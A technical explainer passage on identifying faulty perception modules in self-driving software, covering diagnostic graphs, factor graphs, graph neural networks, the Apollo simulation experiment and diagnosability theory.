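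Suppose a test compares the camera and lidar lists, with illustrative values of p_d = 0.9 and p_a = 0.05 for both. If neither list is wrong, the test passes with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. If only the camera list is wrong, the probability is 0.1 × 0.95, or 9.5%. If both are wrong, it is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

The last figure is a problem when both lists omit the same pedestrian, because their counts match and the test passes, but the model treats a PASS as very unlikely. Whenever p_d is greater than p_a, a second fault makes a FAIL more likely in this model. That is reasonable for unrelated mistakes, but when two detectors miss the same object, the second fault makes a FAIL less likely. Antonante and colleagues found the Noisy-OR effective in their experiments, so perhaps shared misses were too rare there to matter much.

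### A disagreement without an owner

As in the deer run, a failed comparison does not show which of the two lists is wrong, because the test covers misdetections in both.

Other tests can narrow this down. The list of all test results at one moment is called the syndrome. The table shows the part of the syndrome from the six misdetection tests, for a spot that all three sensors can see and where there may or may not be a pedestrian.

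| What has happened | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Camera–fused | Lidar–radar | Lidar–fused | Radar–fused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The camera list omits a real pedestrian | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | PASS | PASS | PASS |
| The lidar list has a ghost, which fusion rejects | FAIL | PASS | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| The lidar list has a ghost, which fusion keeps | FAIL | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | PASS | FAIL |
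| The camera and lidar lists omit a real pedestrian; the others have her | PASS | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | PASS |
| The lidar, radar and fused lists have the same ghost | FAIL | FAIL | FAIL | PASS | PASS | PASS |

With only a camera and a lidar, a pedestrian the camera missed looks the same as a lidar ghost. The radar and fused lists help distinguish these two faults. They cannot distinguish the top row from the bottom row, where only the camera list is correct but every comparison makes it look wrong. Most engineers would still suspect the camera, because one missed pedestrian seems more likely than two sensors falsely detecting the same one. Any diagnostic method has to build in such a preference.

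### The diagnostic graph

A diagnostic graph records which evidence is relevant to which failure modes. It has one set of nodes for failure modes and another for relations, which are either tests or pieces of prior knowledge. An edge connects each failure mode to every relation whose scope includes it.

Each of the eighteen tests connects to two of the sixteen failure modes, such as the misdetections in the camera and lidar lists. If the graph contained only these tests, the four failure modes of the modules would have no edges, and the monitor could infer nothing about them.

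Prior relations between modules and their outputs supply the missing edges. In its simplest form, a prior relation is a function φ(f) that returns 1 if the fault vector f is plausible and 0 if it isn't. The Apollo graph has one for each module, which encodes the rule that if a module's output is wrong, the module is failing. Each of these relations connects to four failure modes, and together they bring the graph's totals to 22 relations and 52 edges.

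The graph represents each test in the same form, as a relation φ(f; z). Given the test's outcome z, the relation is 1 for every fault vector f that could have produced z and 0 for the rest. For example, if the camera–lidar misdetection test fails, the relation rules out every vector in which both misdetections are inactive. The possible diagnoses are the vectors that no relation rules out.

Prior knowledge can also include pairs of failure modes that exclude each other. "Too many outliers" and "not enough features" might be treated this way in the module that extracts points from lidar scans. A relation can also return a likelihood instead of 0 or 1. This would suit sensor fusion, which may well cope with one bad input list but probably not with three. Unlike a test, a prior relation has no measured outcome, so if a designer wrongly assumes that bad fused output always means bad fusion, the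 car's measurements on the road won't correct the assumption.

The terms "syndrome" and "diagnostic graph" come from research on multiprocessor computers that began in the late 1960s. Antonante and colleagues explain that these processors check one another and all perform the same computation, so their answers should be equal. Perception modules, however, output different kinds of data at different rates. A car therefore needs rules about fields of view, matching and tolerances to compare two outputs, and each rule can introduce errors into the test.

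### Tests across time

A monitor can also stack the graphs from successive moments and add tests between them. Antonante and colleagues stacked two graphs in the Apollo experiments. These tests use the same three checks to compare a sensor's current and previous lists. If the camera-based detector lists the pedestrian and then omits her from the next list while she is still in view, the counts differ and the test fails, even if no other sensor covers her.

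If the detector never lists a person, that person is missing from both lists that a temporal test compares, so the test passes. These tests are better at catching flickering detections than lasting blind spots, which may be why they helped only a little. They raised the share of output failure modes that the most accurate method labelled correctly from 96.72% to 96.88%. TRIM's gain from using several frames was also small.

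In the deer run, the alarm stopped once the deer had left the radar's view, so keeping it on would have required data from further back in time. Antonante and colleagues suggest that a better test could predict that the deer had probably not disappeared. Such a test might carry forward the deer's last position from the radar and check whether the lidar lists an obstacle there. Its scope would have to include the radar's earlier list as well as the lidar's current one, since an earlier radar ghost would produce the same FAIL.

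### Module monitors as tests in the graph

Antonante and colleagues intend their graph to use existing monitors. An uncertainty threshold on the camera network becomes a test with one failure mode in its scope, "out-of-distribution sample", and it returns FAIL when the uncertainty exceeds the threshold. The cyclist rule becomes a temporal test. Another existing monitor projects lidar points onto the camera image and checks whether the objects from the two sensors match, so it becomes a test with both sensors' misdetections in its scope. None of these monitors has to change, because the graph needs only each one's result and scope, even when the monitor uses the internals of a network that the graph represents as a black box.

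A monitor that is too noisy to act on alone can still help identify which module is at fault when two disagree. Suppose the camera's object list includes a pedestrian that the lidar's does not, and that a lidar miss and a false camera detection are equally likely. The car also runs TRIM on its lidar-based detector, with the threshold set to catch 80% of the frames with a miss. At that setting, TRIM raised alarms on 50.2% of the frames without a miss. If these rates hold here, an alarm raises the probability that the lidar missed the pedestrian from 50% to 61%, and no alarm lowers it to 29%. Neither result is conclusive, but comparing the camera and lidar lists alone would give no reason to favour either explanation.

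The calculation assumes that the chance of an alarm does not depend on the camera's errors, but a crowded street might well cause errors in both sensors. The alarm might also concern a different object. Because TRIM counts an object as missed if its nearest match is more than 3 metres away, the test's scope would have to include mispositions in the lidar list as well as misdetections.

### Judging errors by their effect on driving

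So far, "system-level" has meant combining evidence from many modules to locate a fault. Other researchers use it to mean judging a perception error by its effect on the vehicle's behaviour, whichever component caused the error.

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, take this approach in simulation. They alter the information that passes from perception to control, without modelling any sensor or detector, and observe what the car does. They simulated 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic signals and injected six types of error into 9,661 of them. Missed detections, blind regions, angular drift, phantom objects and delays all significantly increased the odds of a collision. Linear drift brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase those odds. Findings like these could help a designer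 decide which failure modes most need a test. The framework is for evaluation before release, and it does not need to locate faults because the experimenters inject them.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) applies a similar idea while the car is driving. Before the car carries out a high-level command, a monitor predicts several steps ahead and checks whether the car would stay safe and could still complete its route. If not, the monitor substitutes a cautious fallback action. In 108 simulated runs per method, the share of successful missions rose from about 44% to 73%. The experiment put faults in the commands, not in perception, and the monitor rejects a bad command without working out where it came from.

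This design can miss perception faults because its safety condition depends on the distance and time to a collision. If the car calculates these from an obstacle list that omits a pedestrian, the predicted future looks safe and the monitor accepts the command. Ferreira and colleagues make the same criticism of traditional safety monitors, which check decisions but often rely on an unchecked estimate of the surroundings. A monitor that checks behaviour needs either its own sensors or a perception monitor to warn it when the list is unreliable.

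A monitor of a single component can also account for severity. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) scores such monitors on whether they prevent hazardous misperceptions and whether they ignore benign ones, because needless alarms repeatedly force the driver to take over. The diagnostic graph does not measure severity, but Antonante and colleagues plan to add a risk metric, which a vehicle could use to choose its response.

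### Driving software with no separate modules

All the tests so far need modules whose outputs a monitor can compare. Some developers and researchers instead train a single network end to end to turn sensor data into a planned trajectory. If such a network plans a path through the pedestrian, there may be no list of camera detections that omits her and no fusion module that lost her. This objection is more serious than noisy tests, because it suggests that there may be no faulty module to identify.

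*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, 2026) compared ways of predicting when VAD, an end-to-end planner, would produce a trajectory with a large average error. A classifier trained on the planner's internal values reached an AUROC of 0.868, while a monitor that used only the car's own motion, the driving command and the planned trajectory reached 0.924. For LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes as the car drives, the scores were 0.780 from internal values and 0.825 from outputs alone. Advani concludes that a good score from internal values does not show that they add information beyond what can be observed from outside the network.

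This is encouraging for anyone who has to monitor a network without access to its internals. But the score measures how well a monitor predicts a poor trajectory, and the prediction alone does not identify the cause. The network may have overlooked a pedestrian, or it may have located the pedestrian correctly and planned badly. A fast car may also accumulate a larger error because it covers more ground.

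Some driving models have more than one output to compare. Vision-language-action models describe an intended manoeuvre in words and also produce a trajectory. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether the two are consistent. In a diagnostic graph, this would be a test with two failure modes in its scope, a wrong description and a wrong trajectory, and a FAIL would not show which one was active. The bigger weakness is that both outputs come from the same model. If the model has missed a pedestrian, it may both describe and plan driving straight on, and the test will pass.

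A designer could train the network to output an obstacle list as well as a trajectory, which the formal framework allows because one module can have several outputs. The monitor could then identify a wrong output, but identifying the faulty module would be trivial because there is only one. Agreement between the outputs would also be weaker evidence than agreement between a camera and a radar that work separately. The list might also have little to do with the trajectory. The network could list a pedestrian and still steer towards her, or omit her and still brake. End-to-end training could therefore hinder fault identification mainly by removing independent outputs, which are harder to replace than outputs in general.

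A parallel safety channel could restore some of that independence. *Drive the Thoughts* mentions earlier monitors that check an end-to-end planner's trajectory against the predicted motion of surrounding road users, and hand control to a fallback controller if there is a hazard. If the predictions come from the planner's own network, a pedestrian the planner misses may also be missing from the predictions. If they come from a separate radar- or lidar-based detector, the two channels can conflict, and it may be unclear whether the planner has missed a pedestrian or the detector has reported one who isn't there. A third channel, or a monitor such as TRIM on the separate detector, could help decide which is wrong.

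Faults can still be identified in this form, but less precisely. Knowing that "the end-to-end network is wrong" may be enough for a car to switch to its fallback controller, but it helps an engineer much less than knowing that "the camera-based detector misses pedestrians beside parked trucks". Identification in this form is also largely untested, because Advani's monitors predict failures, the monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* checks consistency, and neither is designed to attribute a fault to a channel. The experimental support for identification still comes from modular software such as Apollo.

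## Inferring which component is faulty

In the Apollo experiments, a monitor had to estimate from eighteen test results which of sixteen failure modes were active. Many sets of faults usually fit the same results, so the monitor needs a rule for choosing one. Antonante and colleagues tried choosing the smallest set that explains the failed tests, the most probable set, and the set predicted by a neural network trained on labelled examples.

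A reduced version of the running example, without the fused list and the modules, is enough to compare them. It has three possible faults (one misdetection in each of the camera, lidar and radar lists) and therefore eight possible fault vectors. Suppose the camera list contains a different number of obstacles from the lidar and radar lists, which agree with each other. Then the camera–lidar and camera–radar misdetection tests fail, and the lidar–radar test passes.

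### The smallest set of faults

Diagnosing a system by looking for a small set of faults that explains its errors is an idea that predates self-driving cars. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter (1987) described the problem as finding the components whose abnormal behaviour would explain a conflict between an observation and a description of how the system should behave. As Antonante and colleagues describe it, the method in De Kleer and Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, published the same year, compares intermediate results with a model's predictions and searches for the smallest set of failing components that explains the incorrect results.

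*How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) defines a conflict as a set of components that cannot all be free of faults, given what is known about the system. If the tests give no false alarms, the two failed comparisons in the example yield the conflicts {camera, lidar} and {camera, radar}. A diagnosis must contain at least one component from every conflict, which makes it a "hitting set". It is minimal if removing any component would leave some conflict unexplained. The minimal diagnoses in the example are {camera} and {lidar, radar}.

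Reiter's theory allows both. Antonante and colleagues choose the smaller set, so their monitor reports the camera as faulty. They also drop the requirement for a model that predicts each component's behaviour, because nobody has one for what a neural network should detect in every possible image. Instead, they use the diagnostic tests and treat the modules as black boxes.

For the full graph, the method solves this problem:

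minimise f_1 + f_2 + ... + f_16

subject to

- for every test that returned FAIL, the entries of f in its scope add up to at least 1;
- for every module, f_module ≥ (f_a + f_b + f_c) / 3, where f_a, f_b and f_c are the three failure modes of its output.

Every entry must be 0 or 1. If any failure mode in the camera list is active, the right-hand side of the second condition is at least 1/3, so the camera-based detector's entry must be 1. With the modules included, explaining the two failed tests by a camera fault therefore requires two active entries, while explaining them by faults in both the lidar and the radar requires four. Problems of this type can be very slow to solve in the worst case, but a perception system has only tens or hundreds of failure modes, and a standard integer-programming solver can solve problems of that size quickly.

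The optimisation problem leaves out tests that passed, because Antonante and colleagues assumed the weakest kind of test, in which a PASS is compatible with any combination of faults. This assumption is cautious but discards useful information. Suppose the camera and lidar disagree, the camera and radar agree, and no test compares the lidar with the radar. An engineer would suspect the lidar, because the radar agrees with the camera. The optimisation uses only the failed test, so the camera and lidar tie, and the solver returns one of them arbitrarily. Constraint programming could list all the solutions and at least reveal the tie.

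The method also has to attribute every FAIL to a fault, so if two sound lists disagree by chance, the smallest explanation still marks one list and one module as faulty.

### The most probable set of faults

A factor graph removes both restrictions by replacing the yes-or-no conditions with probabilities. It has the same nodes and edges as the diagnostic graph, but each relation now returns a number that is higher when a fault vector fits better. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a fault vector f, given the syndrome z:

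μ(f | z) = (1/Z) × ∏ φ_k(f; z_k) × ∏ φ_j(f).

The first product runs over the tests, and each φ_k is the probability of the observed result z_k if f is the true fault vector. The second runs over the prior relations, such as how often each fault occurs. Z is the sum of the same product over all possible fault vectors, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The monitor then reports the vector with the highest probability:

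f* = argmax μ(f | z).

In the example, suppose each list is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, and the tests follow the Noisy-OR model. Each failure mode has the illustrative values from the previous section, a detection probability of 0.9 and a false-alarm probability of 0.05. A comparison of two lists then fails with probability 0.0975 if neither is wrong, 0.905 if one is, and 0.99 if both are.

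If only the camera list is wrong, the product is

(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95) × (0.905 × 0.905 × 0.9025) ≈ 0.0334.

The first bracket is the prior probability of that fault vector. The second is the probability of two failures and a pass. If nothing is wrong, the product is

(0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) × (0.0975 × 0.0975 × 0.9025) ≈ 0.0074.

Adding the products for all eight vectors gives Z ≈ 0.0419, and dividing by Z gives the last column:

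| Lists that are wrong | Prior probability | Probability of these test results | Probability given the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 0.0451 | 0.7392 | 79.6% |
| None | 0.8574 | 0.0086 | 17.6% |
| Lidar only | 0.0451 | 0.0084 | 0.9% |
| Radar only | 0.0451 | 0.0084 | 0.9% |
| Camera and lidar | 0.0024 | 0.0851 | 0.5% |
| Camera and radar | 0.0024 | 0.0851 | 0.5% |
| Lidar and radar | 0.0024 | 0.0082 | 0.05% |
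| All three | 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.003% |

The factor graph and the smallest explanation both point to the camera here. But the factor graph also gives a considerable probability that nothing is wrong, because faults are rare and a comparison of two fault-free lists still fails almost 10% of the time. Lowering the false-alarm probability from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the probability of "camera only" to 97% and cuts that of "none" to about 1%.

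The two methods give different results when the camera–lidar test fails and the other two pass. The smallest explanation has to mark either the camera or the lidar as faulty. With the original values, the factor graph gives a 91% probability that nothing is wrong and just under 5% each to a camera fault and a lidar fault, so it reports no fault. It also uses passed tests, so in the earlier case with no lidar–radar test, it rates a lidar fault 9.5 times as probable as a camera fault.

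The "lidar and radar" row is less convincing because the Noisy-OR model makes two wrong lists so unlikely to agree. If the model instead had two wrong lists agree 90% of the time, the probability of this explanation would rise from 0.05% to about 4%. It would rise further if fog or another common cause made the two faults likely to occur together. The model would still rank the camera as the component most likely to be faulty, even if the lidar and radar were both wrong and the camera was the only correct sensor.

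With three possible faults, the sum can be done by hand. With sixteen, there are 65,536 vectors, which a computer can still enumerate, but stacking two moments in time gives more than four billion. Antonante and colleagues used 100 rounds of belief propagation, in which neighbouring nodes exchange numerical messages about which values fit best. The method is exact on a graph without loops and usually a good approximation otherwise. The Apollo graph has loops because the camera, lidar and radar lists are all compared with one another.

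The real detection and false-alarm probabilities are unknown, so Antonante and colleagues fitted the graph's parameters to labelled data. Training adjusts the parameters until the true fault vector scores higher than the wrong ones, and measures error by the number of wrong entries. This rewards correct vectors more than accurate probabilities, so an engineer would need to check a figure such as 79.6% from a trained monitor before treating it as a real frequency.

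### A neural network on the same graph

A graph neural network skips the explicit probabilities and learns to predict the faults directly. Each failure mode and each test result becomes a node, and edges join the nodes that take part in the same relation. A test node starts with its result. A failure-mode node starts with the share of training samples in which that failure mode was active. The network then updates the list of numbers e_i at each node i several times:

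e_i(k+1) = update( e_i(k), aggregate{ e_j(k) : j is a neighbour of i } ).

The network learns the weights in "update" and "aggregate" from labelled examples. After the last round, a final layer uses each failure-mode node's numbers to predict whether that failure mode is active.

With enough examples of shared misses in its training data, such a network could in principle learn that the lidar and radar tend to miss the same objects, which the Noisy-OR cannot represent. However, an engineer would have no table like the one above to check. Antonante and colleagues tried four architectures, and GraphSAGE was the most accurate on single moments.

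### The Apollo experiment

In 2022, Antonante and colleagues tested these methods by running version 7 of Apollo in LGSVL, an open-source driving simulator from LG. They used the eighteen tests to monitor the four modules and sixteen failure modes of the running example. The simulated car drove through ten difficult scenarios, including ones where a pedestrian emerged from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck blocked the lane, a cyclist crossed an intersection in front of the car, or two turkeys walked into the road. The researchers also varied the time of day and added rain and fog.

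The dataset has 1,650 samples, each with its test results and true fault vector, split into 1,320 for training, 165 for validation and 165 for the final test. At one sample every 0.3 seconds, that is just over eight minutes of driving. The test samples came from the same ten scenarios as the training samples, and samples taken so close together can be nearly identical, so the results are weak evidence of how well the trained methods would work on an unfamiliar street.

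Two simple baselines provided a comparison. The plain baseline marks every failure mode in the scope of a failed test as active. The ranked baseline uses an order of reliability that the designers set in advance, with the radar first, followed by sensor fusion, the lidar and the camera. When a test fails, this baseline marks only the less reliable of the two lists. Both baselines mark a module as faulty if they have marked its output.

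The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent. Identification accuracy is the share of individual failure modes that the method labelled correctly. Detection accuracy is the share of samples in which the method correctly determined whether any fault was present.

| Method | Identification, all | Identification, outputs | Identification, modules | Detection, overall | Detection, outputs | Detection, modules |
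|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.30 | 96.72 | 83.03 | 76.67 | 88.48 | 64.85 |
| GraphSAGE | 92.84 | 96.46 | 81.97 | 76.67 | 89.09 | 64.24 |
| Ranked baseline | 92.39 | 94.65 | 85.61 | 89.09 | 89.09 | 89.09 |
| Smallest explanation | 91.06 | 93.69 | 83.18 | 89.09 | 89.09 | 89.09 |
| Plain baseline | 84.85 | 89.09 | 72.12 | 89.09 | 89.09 | 89.09 |

(The paper's text gives 96.72% as the factor graph's overall identification accuracy, but its table shows that this figure covers only the outputs.)

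The factor graph identified faults best overall, though its lead over the ranked baseline was small. Of the 2,640 entries in the test set (165 × 16), the factor graph got 177 wrong and the ranked baseline 201. The ranked baseline did better on the modules alone, but its success depends on the designers' ranking being right for the faults that occur. For example, if the lidar reports a ghost, the camera–lidar test fails and the ranked baseline wrongly marks the camera, because the camera comes first in its ranking.

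All the methods except GCNII were fast. The factor graph took 0.79 milliseconds on average, finding the smallest explanation took 3.25, GraphSAGE took 0.59 and the baselines took 0.10. GCNII, a much deeper graph neural network, took about 20 milliseconds. With two stacked moments, the factor graph took 2.53 milliseconds according to the table of running times and 3.8 according to the text. Either time is negligible when the tests run every 300 milliseconds, so speed gives little reason to prefer one method over another.

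### Why the best identifier was a poor detector

The plain baseline was by far the worst at identifying which component was faulty, but it correctly judged whether a fault was present in 89.09% of samples, compared with 76.67% for the factor graph.

Part of the explanation is that the identification and detection scores measure different things. Suppose the camera's list omits a pedestrian who appears in the other three lists. All three comparisons with the camera fail, so the plain baseline marks misdetections in all four lists and faults in all four modules. Six of those eight marks are wrong, which lowers the identification score. The detection score depends only on whether the baseline correctly reports that a fault is present, which it does here, so the extra marks don't lower it.

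The factor graph can also treat a failed test as a false alarm, as it did above when only the camera–lidar test failed. Antonante and colleagues attribute the factor graph's lower detection accuracy to this. They conclude that a simple baseline is good enough for detection and that factor graphs should be used for identification.

Their own figures suggest a more important cause, since almost all of the factor graph's deficit in overall detection comes from the module entries. The overall score averages one score for the output entries and one for the module entries. The factor graph was right on the output entries in 146 of the 165 samples, against 147 for the plain baseline, but it was right on the module entries in only 107.

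This is odd, because the labels tied each module to its output, so a sample had a faulty module exactly when it had a faulty output. In at least 39 samples, the factor graph's answers must have contradicted each other, for instance by marking an output as faulty but no module. Using only the output entries for detection would avoid nearly all of the loss. With two stacked moments, the factor graph's output entries even detected faults more accurately than the plain baseline (91.41% against 85.28%), although the smallest explanation did better than both, at 93.25%.

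A designer could also use different decision rules for detecting a fault and for identifying the faulty component. The most probable fault vector is a sensible basis for identification, but it can be a bad basis for an alarm. When only the camera–lidar test fails in the worked example, the most probable vector contains no fault, yet the seven vectors that do contain one have a combined probability of 9.4%. A car programmed to slow down whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 5% would do so here. Antonante and colleagues did not test such a threshold, so the reversal partly reflects how they extracted an answer from the factor graph.

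### How high accuracy can hide missed faults

An identification accuracy of 96.72% for the outputs is weak evidence that a monitor finds faults well, because most outputs are correct at most moments and a monitor can score well by rarely reporting anything. Precision, the share of reported faults that are real, and recall, the share of real faults that the monitor reports, are more informative. The factor graph had a precision of 85.22% and a recall of 67.12%. GraphSAGE had a higher precision of 87.25% but a lower recall of 60.96%.

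It is possible to work back from these percentages to the underlying counts. The test set had 165 × 12 = 1,980 output entries, and the published figures fit the following:

| | Factor graph | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Active failure modes in the outputs | 146 | 146 |
| Correctly reported | 98 | 89 |
| Missed | 48 | 57 |
| Reported but not active | 17 | 13 |

The factor graph got 65 of 1,980 entries wrong, an accuracy of 96.72%. Nearly three quarters of those mistakes were missed faults, and the factor graph missed about one in three active failure modes.

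A monitor that never reported any fault would have labelled the other 1,834 entries correctly and scored 92.6%, higher than the plain baseline's 89.09% and only about one percentage point below the smallest explanation. The identification table therefore understates the value of the plain baseline, which catches a large share of the faults but also reports many false ones. Accuracy gives equal weight to a missed pedestrian and an unnecessary alarm, which are very different mistakes for a car.

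Using two moments improved precision more than accuracy. For the best-performing method, precision on the outputs rose from around 90% to 97%.

The experiment was also small. The test outputs contained only 146 active failure modes, and many must have come from the same incidents, since the system can miss the same pedestrian for several samples in a row. A difference of a few points between two methods could easily change with another set of scenarios.

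### What the module labels could not test

The module scores have a deeper problem. They rest on the rule that a module is faulty exactly when its output is wrong, so a monitor only had to find the wrong outputs and mark the modules that produced them, without having to work out where a fault began.

The module column mostly measures how well each method reproduced the labelling rule, and none of the trained methods did even this very well. Suppose that, instead of using the factor graph's own module entries, we marked a module as faulty whenever the factor graph had marked any failure mode of its output. Each output mistake could then cause at most one module mistake. The factor graph made 65 output mistakes, so at most 65 of the 660 module entries would be wrong, for an accuracy of at least 90.2%. Its actual module accuracy was 83.03%, and the best in the table was 85.61%.

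The rule can even penalise a correct diagnosis. When the camera and lidar lists both misplaced a parked van, sensor fusion matched their entries correctly and passed on the wrong position. A monitor that identified the two detectors as the source of the error and the fusion module as working correctly would lose a point, because fusion is also labelled faulty. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a monitor can identify wrong outputs in simulation, but it doesn't show whether a monitor can find the root cause.

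To test that, the experimenters would have to break one module on purpose, record which one, and see whether the monitor identified it after the error had spread to later outputs. Possenti and colleagues provide a tool that could help, with 94 routines for adding faults to camera, lidar and radar data. For each frame, it records the fault's category, the affected subsystem and the severity. Those labels don't depend on whether a detector's output was wrong. But the routines imitate the symptoms of faults, and nobody has calibrated their severity against real sensors. Possenti and colleagues advise treating results as evidence of sensitivity, and they would want any diagnosis trained on synthetic faults validated on real degraded data.

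### Later work and rival methods

By late 2026, no independent replication of the Apollo experiment appears to have been published, nor any trial of the three methods on real roads. Antonante and colleagues left real data to future work. One obstacle is the scarcity, reported by Possenti and colleagues, of public datasets that combine several sensors and label their anomalies, apart from those that cover bad weather. A factor graph fitted in a simulator would probably need refitting for real sensors, since its false-alarm rates depend on how often fault-free detectors disagree.

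The closest thing to a root-cause test comes from software further along the driving pipeline. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents HINT, a tool for debugging Apollo 9.0 after a failed simulated drive. The researchers create each case by putting a known bug into otherwise working software, so they know in advance which module is faulty. Their collection has 63 injected bugs and nine historical ones from Apollo's public records.

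One of the historical bugs shows why finding the source is difficult. The car stays behind an almost stationary vehicle, although it has room to overtake. The mistake appears in the car's plan, but the plan is reasonable given the forecast that the other vehicle will get in the way. That forecast is wrong because a faulty filter in the prediction module discards the correct one. A monitor that flagged every abnormal output could easily identify the planner as the source of the fault.

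HINT uses a language model to propose which module is at fault, then uses the recording to check whether the module's output follows from its inputs, fits what later modules did, and makes sense given the map and nearby obstacles. It then classifies the anomaly as a source fault, a propagated effect, a compensating response or something incidental. HINT identified the right module for eight of the nine historical bugs (88.9%). When Zheng and colleagues removed the step that reconstructs the traffic scene, this fell to 33.3%. Most of the remaining errors involved confusing modules with closely related functions.

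HINT also outperformed a method that flags a module whenever its output breaks a rule for that module. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to error propagation, because a module's output can be abnormal due to an error in an earlier module. This supports the criticism of the 2022 labels, which treat a module with abnormal output as the faulty one. It does not show that HINT could replace a perception monitor, because the bugs were in prediction, planning and control. HINT also analyzes failures only after they happen, and it reconstructs the scene partly from the simulator's own state, which a car on the road does not have.

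Designers write diagnostic graphs by hand, but *SDVDiag* (2025), a platform for diagnosing connected-vehicle functions, builds its graph while the software runs. It traces which services depend on one another, looks for causal relations between their performance metrics, and removes causal links between services that have no dependency. This could keep the graph up to date as software changes. It seems less suited to perception errors, because a detector can miss a pedestrian without any change in its speed or memory use. *DySR-GNN* (2026) applies a graph neural network to a related problem, root-cause analysis of sensor time series from automotive hardware-in-the-loop tests, in which real vehicle electronics run against a simulated environment.

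A more direct challenge to the diagnostic graph comes from Han, Taheri and colleagues (2025), in *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems*. They object that identification by comparing sensors requires redundant sensors, which can be expensive. Their alternative is to predict what a set of test results would look like under each possible fault, given how the vehicle is moving, and to compare the predictions with the actual results. If w_i is the current weight of fault i, and r is a new set of test results after control input u, the weight becomes

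w_i(new) = w_i × p(r | u, fault i) / Σ_j [ w_j × p(r | u, fault j) ].

This inference uses Bayes' rule, as in the worked example, except that each hypothesis contains exactly one fault. The tests return measurements, such as an image's sharpness or number of visual features, as well as PASS or FAIL. A damaged lens and a scene with few features may both reduce the number of usable points, but the damaged lens also leaves some pixels stationary while the camera moves.

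In its active form, the method chooses control inputs that make the possible faults easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying too far from the planned path. Han and colleagues tested it on a simulated spacecraft that observes an asteroid with a single camera. The three possible faults were a rapidly changing view, a damaged sensor and a lack of visible detail. Every method they tried, including simple thresholds, identified severe faults within 0.4 seconds, but only the active method succeeded when the fault was mild. The passive version, which observes without changing the spacecraft's motion, failed to detect the mild motion-related fault.

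That result suggests that one sensor can sometimes provide enough evidence if the vehicle is free to move to collect it. A spacecraft can turn its camera slightly at little risk, but a car in traffic can safely make few manoeuvres just to test a sensor. The comparison did not include a diagnostic graph, so it does not show which approach identifies faults better when both can be used. Han and colleagues also assume that only one fault is present at a time, which would exclude the moment in the deer run when the camera and the lidar both missed the animal.

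## How many faults can be identified at once

A diagnostic graph allows for several simultaneous faults, but its tests can identify only a limited number at once. This limit, called *diagnosability*, is the largest number κ such that two different sets of up to κ active failure modes never produce the same syndrome. If no more than κ failure modes are active, only one set of up to κ failure modes fits the test results. Antonante and colleagues took the idea from research on computers that test their own parts.

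### Five processors in a ring

*On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems* (Preparata, Metze and Chien, 1966) models a computer as a set of units that test one another. A fault-free unit always reports correctly on the unit it tests, but a faulty unit may report anything. The problem is to work out from these reports which units are faulty.

Their example has five units in a ring, where each unit tests the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. A report of 0 means "fault-free" and 1 means "faulty":

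| Faulty units | 1 tests 2 | 2 tests 3 | 3 tests 4 | 4 tests 5 | 5 tests 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Units 1 and 2 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If at most one unit is faulty, the reports are enough to identify it, because the 1 that follows three 0s around the ring refers to the faulty unit. If two units may be faulty, the reports can be ambiguous. For example, the reports 1, 0, 0, 0, 1 fit either a fault in unit 1 alone or faults in units 1 and 2, so the status of unit 2 is unknown. The ring's diagnosability is therefore 1.

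However, Unit 1 is faulty under both explanations. Preparata and colleagues show that with up to two faults in this ring, the reports are always enough to identify at least one faulty unit. A technician can then replace that unit and rerun the tests. But a car has no spare lidar-based detector to swap in while it drives, so it needs to identify all the faults in one step.

To identify up to t faulty units in one step, a system of n units needs

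- n ≥ 2t + 1, and
- at least t other units testing each unit.

Without a fault-free majority, the units could split into two equal halves, each reporting its own members as fault-free and the others as faulty. The reports would be the same whichever half was faulty. Each unit also needs at least t testers, because with fewer, all of its testers could be faulty at once. No reliable report would then depend on whether the unit itself was working. The ring has enough units for t = 2, but each unit has only one tester.

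In *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (1974), Hakimi and Amin proved that these two conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other. Otherwise, a third condition must also hold: for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p units must test more than p units outside the group.

To see why, suppose that every unit in such a group is fault-free and that the group tests only p of the 2t − p units outside it. The other 2t − 2p units have no tester in the group, and they can split into two equal halves that report each other as faulty. Either half, together with the p tested units, could then be the set of t faulty units, and the group has no test that would distinguish the two cases.

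### A localization system at one instant and over three

In a 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues applied these conditions to a system of eleven modules that estimates a car's position. The modules test each other. For example, the module that estimates motion from camera images can report a camera fault if an image is too dark, and the map reader can reject a satellite position that lies in water.

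The system is only 1-diagnosable. Every module has at least two testers, so the first two conditions would allow two faults, but the third does not. One module estimates position from satellite data, another matches lidar scans to a map, and a fusion module combines all the estimates. The other eight modules test the fusion module but neither of the two position modules. If the fusion module and one of the position modules are faulty, the position modules may report each other as faulty, and the fusion module, the only other module that tests them, is unreliable.

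Tests that compare results from different times can raise the number of identifiable faults. Three modules publish results 100 times a second: the one that reads the motion sensors, the one that integrates their measurements, and the fusion module. The graph of these three modules is 1-diagnosable at a single instant. Antonante and colleagues stacked three instants, covering 0.02 seconds, and added tests between instants one and two steps apart, which made the stacked graph 3-diagnosable.

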